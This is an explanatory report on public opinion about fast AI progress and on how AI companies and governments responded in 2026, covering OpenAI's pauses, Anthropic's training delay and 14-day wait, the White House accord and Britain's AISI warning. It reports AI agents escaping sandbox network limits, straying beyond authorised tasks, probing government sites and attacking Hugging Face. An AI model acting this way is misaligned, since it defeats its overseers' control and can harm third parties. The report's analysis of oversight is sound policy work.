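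The public does expect benefits from AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Americans expected it to help medical research and only 16% expected it to do harm there. *When Will AI Transform Society* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Sweden, where people mostly thought progress in fields such as medicine was probable but dramatic changes to society were unlikely. According to the study, it is unclear how well informed these guesses are.

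### Can information change people's minds?

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults to test whether news of fast progress changes opinions, in March 2024 according to ScienceBlog. They randomly assigned some people to see a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to Menon's university (UC Merced, 2025). A control group saw no forecast.

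According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the early dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs. They didn't meaningfully change when people expected job losses, or their support for retraining workers or a universal basic income. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the difference between two groups on an evenly split yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points. The experiment could have missed a small effect on opinion, but probably not a large one.

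AI experts' views also changed little when researchers gave them articles about AI safety to read. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), the experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

A longer and more intense event seems to have had a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after it, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described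 experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

These people had chosen to attend, and their estimates were already high. The study had no comparison group, and nobody knows whether the change lasted a month. Still, the result fits the idea that newcomers are easiest to persuade. Pew's series fits it too, since concern rose most when many people were hearing about modern AI for the first time.

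These three studies used forecasts or arguments instead of measurements. Telling someone that experts expect trouble by 2026 is different from showing them that a model can now do a task it failed last year. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) asked German employers how much of the work in four tax and auditing occupations machines could do, showed some of them an official research institute's assessments, and then asked whether they wanted to change their answers. Researchers could do the same with the public and the latest time horizons, to see whether people who learn that AI is more capable than they thought also become more worried, or want the government to do something different.

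### Did the public notice the acceleration?

METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025. If the public had noticed a similar speedup, people's answers to repeated survey questions should have started to change around then.

Most of the evidence suggests that public unease about AI predates the recent fast progress. By 2023, 62% of registered voters were at least somewhat concerned about AI's growth. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found widespread support for slowing advanced AI in a survey that ran from 2021 to 2023. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). That was about two months after the change METR found, and before anyone outside Anthropic had reported it. Between 2025 and June 2026, Pew's overall measure of concern rose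 by only two points.

Opinion changed more in some groups and on some questions. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 47% to 55% in the year to June 2026. Quinnipiac compared its March 2026 results with those of April 2025.

| Opinion | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
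| I am concerned that AI may make my own job obsolete (employed people) | 21% | 30% |

Part of the change in the first row came from people forming an opinion. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 8 points, from 54% to 62%, compared with 11 points among all respondents.

These changes could be a response to faster progress, but worry about jobs explains them at least as well. Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Someone looking for a first job can see companies cutting staff without knowing whether the best models are improving by 15 points a year or 30. Direct experience of better models is a less likely explanation, because the share of people who felt that AI already affected their daily lives hardly changed between Quinnipiac's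 two polls.

Surveys a year apart can't separate the effect of a new model from that of a round of layoffs, but a daily survey has a better chance. Since April 2024, *Support for AI Development* (2024) has surveyed 11 people a day, drawn at random from about 90,000 users of a website for paid research participants. With about 330 answers a month, it can detect a month-to-month change of roughly eight points on a yes-or-no question. It could show whether opinion shifted sharply after the Mythos announcement or the Hugging Face attack, at least among people who take surveys for money, but it would easily miss a shift as small as the two points in Pew's latest figures.

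## What have companies and governments done in response?

Between August and December 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic postponed a training run, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Britain proposed an international agreement on AI. Most of these steps began before METR published its findings on 5 November, and accidents prompted several of them.

### The evidence dilemma

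The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on early, weak evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but one that waits for strong evidence may act too late.

Waiting is riskier when progress is fast. Suppose a government needs nine months of data to confirm that the pace has changed, and another 18 months to pass a law and bring it into force. If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months, that horizon will be more than 100 times as long by the time the law applies. But a government that acts on the first high score may burden a whole industry because of one unusually good model.

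In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thinks research on AI's risks could take decades to mature, so companies should adopt rough rules early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. Many of these rules are if-then commitments. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company will put certain protections in place before going further. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, and someone who thinks no model will ever reach the threshold gives up little by accepting it.

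### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes the spring 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Anthropic promised new security protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company or, more relevant here, if it could speed up AI development too much.

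In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic compared the speed-up from AI with a factor of 2. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's range implies a speed-up from AI of between about 1.2 and 2.6, which is too wide to tell which side of 2 the company is on. With evidence this uncertain, a threshold alone doesn't settle whether Anthropic must take precautions. It must if it has to show that the factor is below 2 to avoid them, but not if someone first has to show that the factor is above 2.

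Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration", though the company took a different view in August. Amodei has since written that AI can't yet build its own successor without people. That doesn't refute Cotra's view, because AI could dramatically speed up research long before it could do all the research itself.

Anthropic also commits to less than it once did when its models cross a threshold. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company could often argue that its lead is too small.

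Anthropic had changed its commitments before. In 2023 it promised to define its level-four safety measures, including warning-sign tests, by the time a model reached level three. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 as a level-three model in May 2025 without publishing those tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old rule, and that its policy did define the abilities that would require level four. Karnofsky expects early rules to need frequent revision, but a company can also revise a rule because it has become inconvenient, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind of revision they are seeing.

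### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause involved both a capability threshold and an accident. On 7 August, the company said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

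The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Within days, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

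By 1 December British officials had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have done much of the work on it before September, so its existence doesn't show how long the pause lasted or how much delay it caused.

An accident is a clear reason to pause, because a company that has hacked a stranger's computer can't claim that the evidence is ambiguous. But research could double in speed without an accident, and a company that waits for one before pausing would then carry on as before.

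### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack was public knowledge, but outsiders could not examine Anthropic's own acceleration until METR's report appeared nearly eight weeks later, and then only in part.

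Amodei's plan had three steps. First, developers would give embedded evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei emphasized the evaluators most, because an agreement to slow down does little good if nobody can see whether companies are keeping it.

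Campaigners had called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little then, because studying AI's dangers with the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers could now learn enough in an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman as agreeing that developers need to pace frontier AI development. OpenAI also made the same promise about evaluators.

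Four days after the essay, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The groups based their case on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and cited no measurement of the pace of AI progress.

### The White House accord

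On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord also called for steps similar to embedded evaluators. Better oversight could help outsiders detect an acceleration, but a company with excellent controls, a careful auditor and a diligent board committee could still develop AI just as quickly.

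### The warning to Britain's prime minister

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and he published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

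Some of their evidence concerned how much research AI now does. Inc. Russia reports that the average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Like Anthropic's count of running agents, this figure measures how much the agents are used, not what they achieve. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

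The directors thought partial automation could be dangerous too. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking. Errors those systems miss could affect later models.

They also acknowledged weaknesses in their case. Progress might slow because of shortages of computing power or training data, or because AI can't interpret ambiguous results on its own. Much of their data came from the developers' internal assessments, so the independent judgement Burnham was getting rested partly on the companies' own figures.

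AISI's own evidence on hacking is better. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.3-fold if it doubles every five.

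On 1 December AISI published a further result, from a test on a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in just over five hours. There were no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company, but AISI called its findings a "floor, not a ceiling". A model broke through the first time AISI used the test, so the test can't measure how quickly later models improve.

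AISI's access to models depends on the companies. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The December result shows that the institute did test some of OpenAI's best models. The institute planned to run the same test on other companies' models later.

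### Burnham's G20 proposal

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
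- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from bad actors.

None of these would directly limit the pace of progress. AISI also planned to draft voluntary standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, including some on transparency about automated research. These standards could give outsiders more of the information that METR had to negotiate for.

Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every five months, it will have grown more than fivefold by then.

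The government's domestic measures would be useful however fast AI advances. They include £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, and a bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei published his second essay and announced several limits on Anthropic's own work.

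| Measure | What Anthropic is holding back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | 14 days |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
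| Limited internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it tests the model and strengthens its controls |

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes six weeks as the delay to a model's release, but Amodei was referring to the start of pretraining. A model has to go through further training and testing after pretraining starts, so the public may not notice the effect of the delay for many months.

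Anthropic said it wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, quotes Amodei as saying the company moved more staff to security and fixed over 18,000 security issues, though the number doesn't show how serious they were. He promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

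Amodei considers six weeks substantial in a close race. Six weeks is about a ninth of the extra year that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year on its own index, six weeks of progress comes to about 3.3 points. The company will probably lose less, because it can keep improving its existing models and preparing the next one.

### What a waiting period would do

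Anthropic requires itself to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows the reaction to keep it from running out of control.

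If a company finishes a new model every 90 days and keeps using the previous one while it waits, it loses some research in each 90-day period. The middle columns of the table show this loss in days of work at the company's new, faster speed. The last column shows how many times a year one model could help build the next if training took no time.

| Wait | Lost if each model makes research 20% faster | Lost if each model doubles the speed of research | Most rounds of self-improvement in a year |
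|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 4 |

Waiting sacrifices little while AI is only a useful assistant and much more if each model greatly speeds up research. Amodei's comparison is good in that respect. But a 14-day wait would hardly restrain a very fast process, since it would still allow up to 26 rounds a year. Even with a 90-day wait, gains could build up from one model to the next, and four rounds that each doubled the speed of research would make it 16 times as fast. The wait helps mainly if people use the time to study the new model and can block its use if they find a problem.

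The speed limit is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. The others are risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. For the last, Johnson reports that Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but preferred blocking the training or deployment of a model until its safeguards matched its abilities. Unlike a limit on computing power, this would let a company go faster by making its models safer.

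### Can outsiders verify the delay?

Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough. A company could announce a delay when it was waiting for new chips, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

The best public evidence of a company's response is in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason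 not to invent the delay.

This legal risk makes it more believable that there was a delay, but it doesn't confirm every detail. "More than a month" fits "at least six weeks" but is less precise, and the quoted passage gives no start or end date. The stated reason was protection against theft, and only the November account mentioned improving alignment. To win a lawsuit, investors would also have to find out that the statement was false, which would be difficult without internal records.

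The 14-day rule is even harder to check. An agent that improves the software for running experiments might help both safety and capabilities researchers, and Anthropic decides which kind of work it counts as. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei promises no public log of what each new model did during the 14-day wait.

Embedded evaluators could check both measures by comparing planning documents with records of which computing jobs ran and when. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Mowshowitz supports the idea, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he says the companies haven't given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators would need to see far fewer secrets to check a start date than to check what caused the acceleration METR measured, so checking a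 start date would be a good early test of the arrangement.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise is poor evidence of whether investors regarded the delay as a serious sacrifice, because the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, and many funds had to buy them regardless of what Amodei wrote.

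### Evidence, accidents and politics

The dates help show what prompted each response, although several had more than one cause.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pauses | August | The Hugging Face attack and new evidence about Astra's hacking ability |
| Amodei's first essay | 12 September | Anthropic's internal evidence and the Hugging Face attack |
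| OpenAI's broader pause | Late September | Accidents involving its agents |
| White House accord | 29 September | Politics, after a summer of accidents and warnings |
| Anthropic's training delay | By 26 October | Concern about theft and safety, according to Anthropic |
| Burnham's warning | 30 November | AISI's evidence and a cyberattack on a government department |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 30 November | Evidence that AI was speeding up AI research |

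Anthropic disclosed the training delay to investors ten days before METR's report came out, so the report can't have prompted the delay. But Anthropic's leaders already had the data that METR was studying, and it may have influenced them. The 14-day wait is more closely connected to METR's findings, because it targets the process that METR thought was causing most of the acceleration.

Burnham's G20 plan also predates METR's report. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported it on 23 September. The urgency increased in November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a committee transcript published by the MP who questioned the prime minister. In it, Burnham quotes AISI's letter, mentions conversations with developers, and says Britain's cyber security agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous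 six months combined. A week earlier, an attack had forced parts of the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The attack made AI's dangers easier to explain to voters, but it was evidence of misuse and had little to do with whether AI research was accelerating.

Amodei published his proposals for Congress less than a month after US midterm elections in which, Johnson writes, many voters turned against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence. If his company expected regulation, it had a reason to propose its own version first.

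### The case against slowing down

Trump objects that America has to win. In September he wrote, in a post quoted by WSOC-TV, that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he signed the accord, which is consistent with this position because it left the companies to police themselves. The American counterpart of AISI, the British institute, receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget.

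Slowing down could be dangerous if a less careful developer took the lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay that held back all American developers but no Chinese ones would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and repeated delays could use up the rest. He therefore supports tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft. On 4 December, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's security was at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. If that is right, China could catch up by stealing a model, and a delay spent improving security might protect the American lead better than six more weeks of research.

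However, the chip controls make China less likely to agree to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's monopoly. China has little reason to slow down if the plan is also meant to keep it permanently behind.

Rivals have also kept releasing models. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan website Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. On 30 November OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence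 and asked other developers to join it, but Tech Trenches notes that it proposed no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

Other critics think the proposed rules would protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that the leading developers can afford "armies of lawyers" and would write the rules. He also objected that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could shut it down. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share sale, can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can.

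Amodei answers that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. If the waiting period covered only models that advance the frontier, it might even help challengers, because a company that was catching up could use its new model immediately. The costs of audits and testing would still fall hardest on a small company just as it reached the frontier. Critics could also note that Amodei now says in his essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, whereas the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have overridden some state rules.

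Mowshowitz has the opposite objection to the plan, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. The answer would show whether he disagrees with supporters of a pause mainly about whether China would join and how anyone could check, or would still oppose a pause even with a perfectly verifiable agreement with China.
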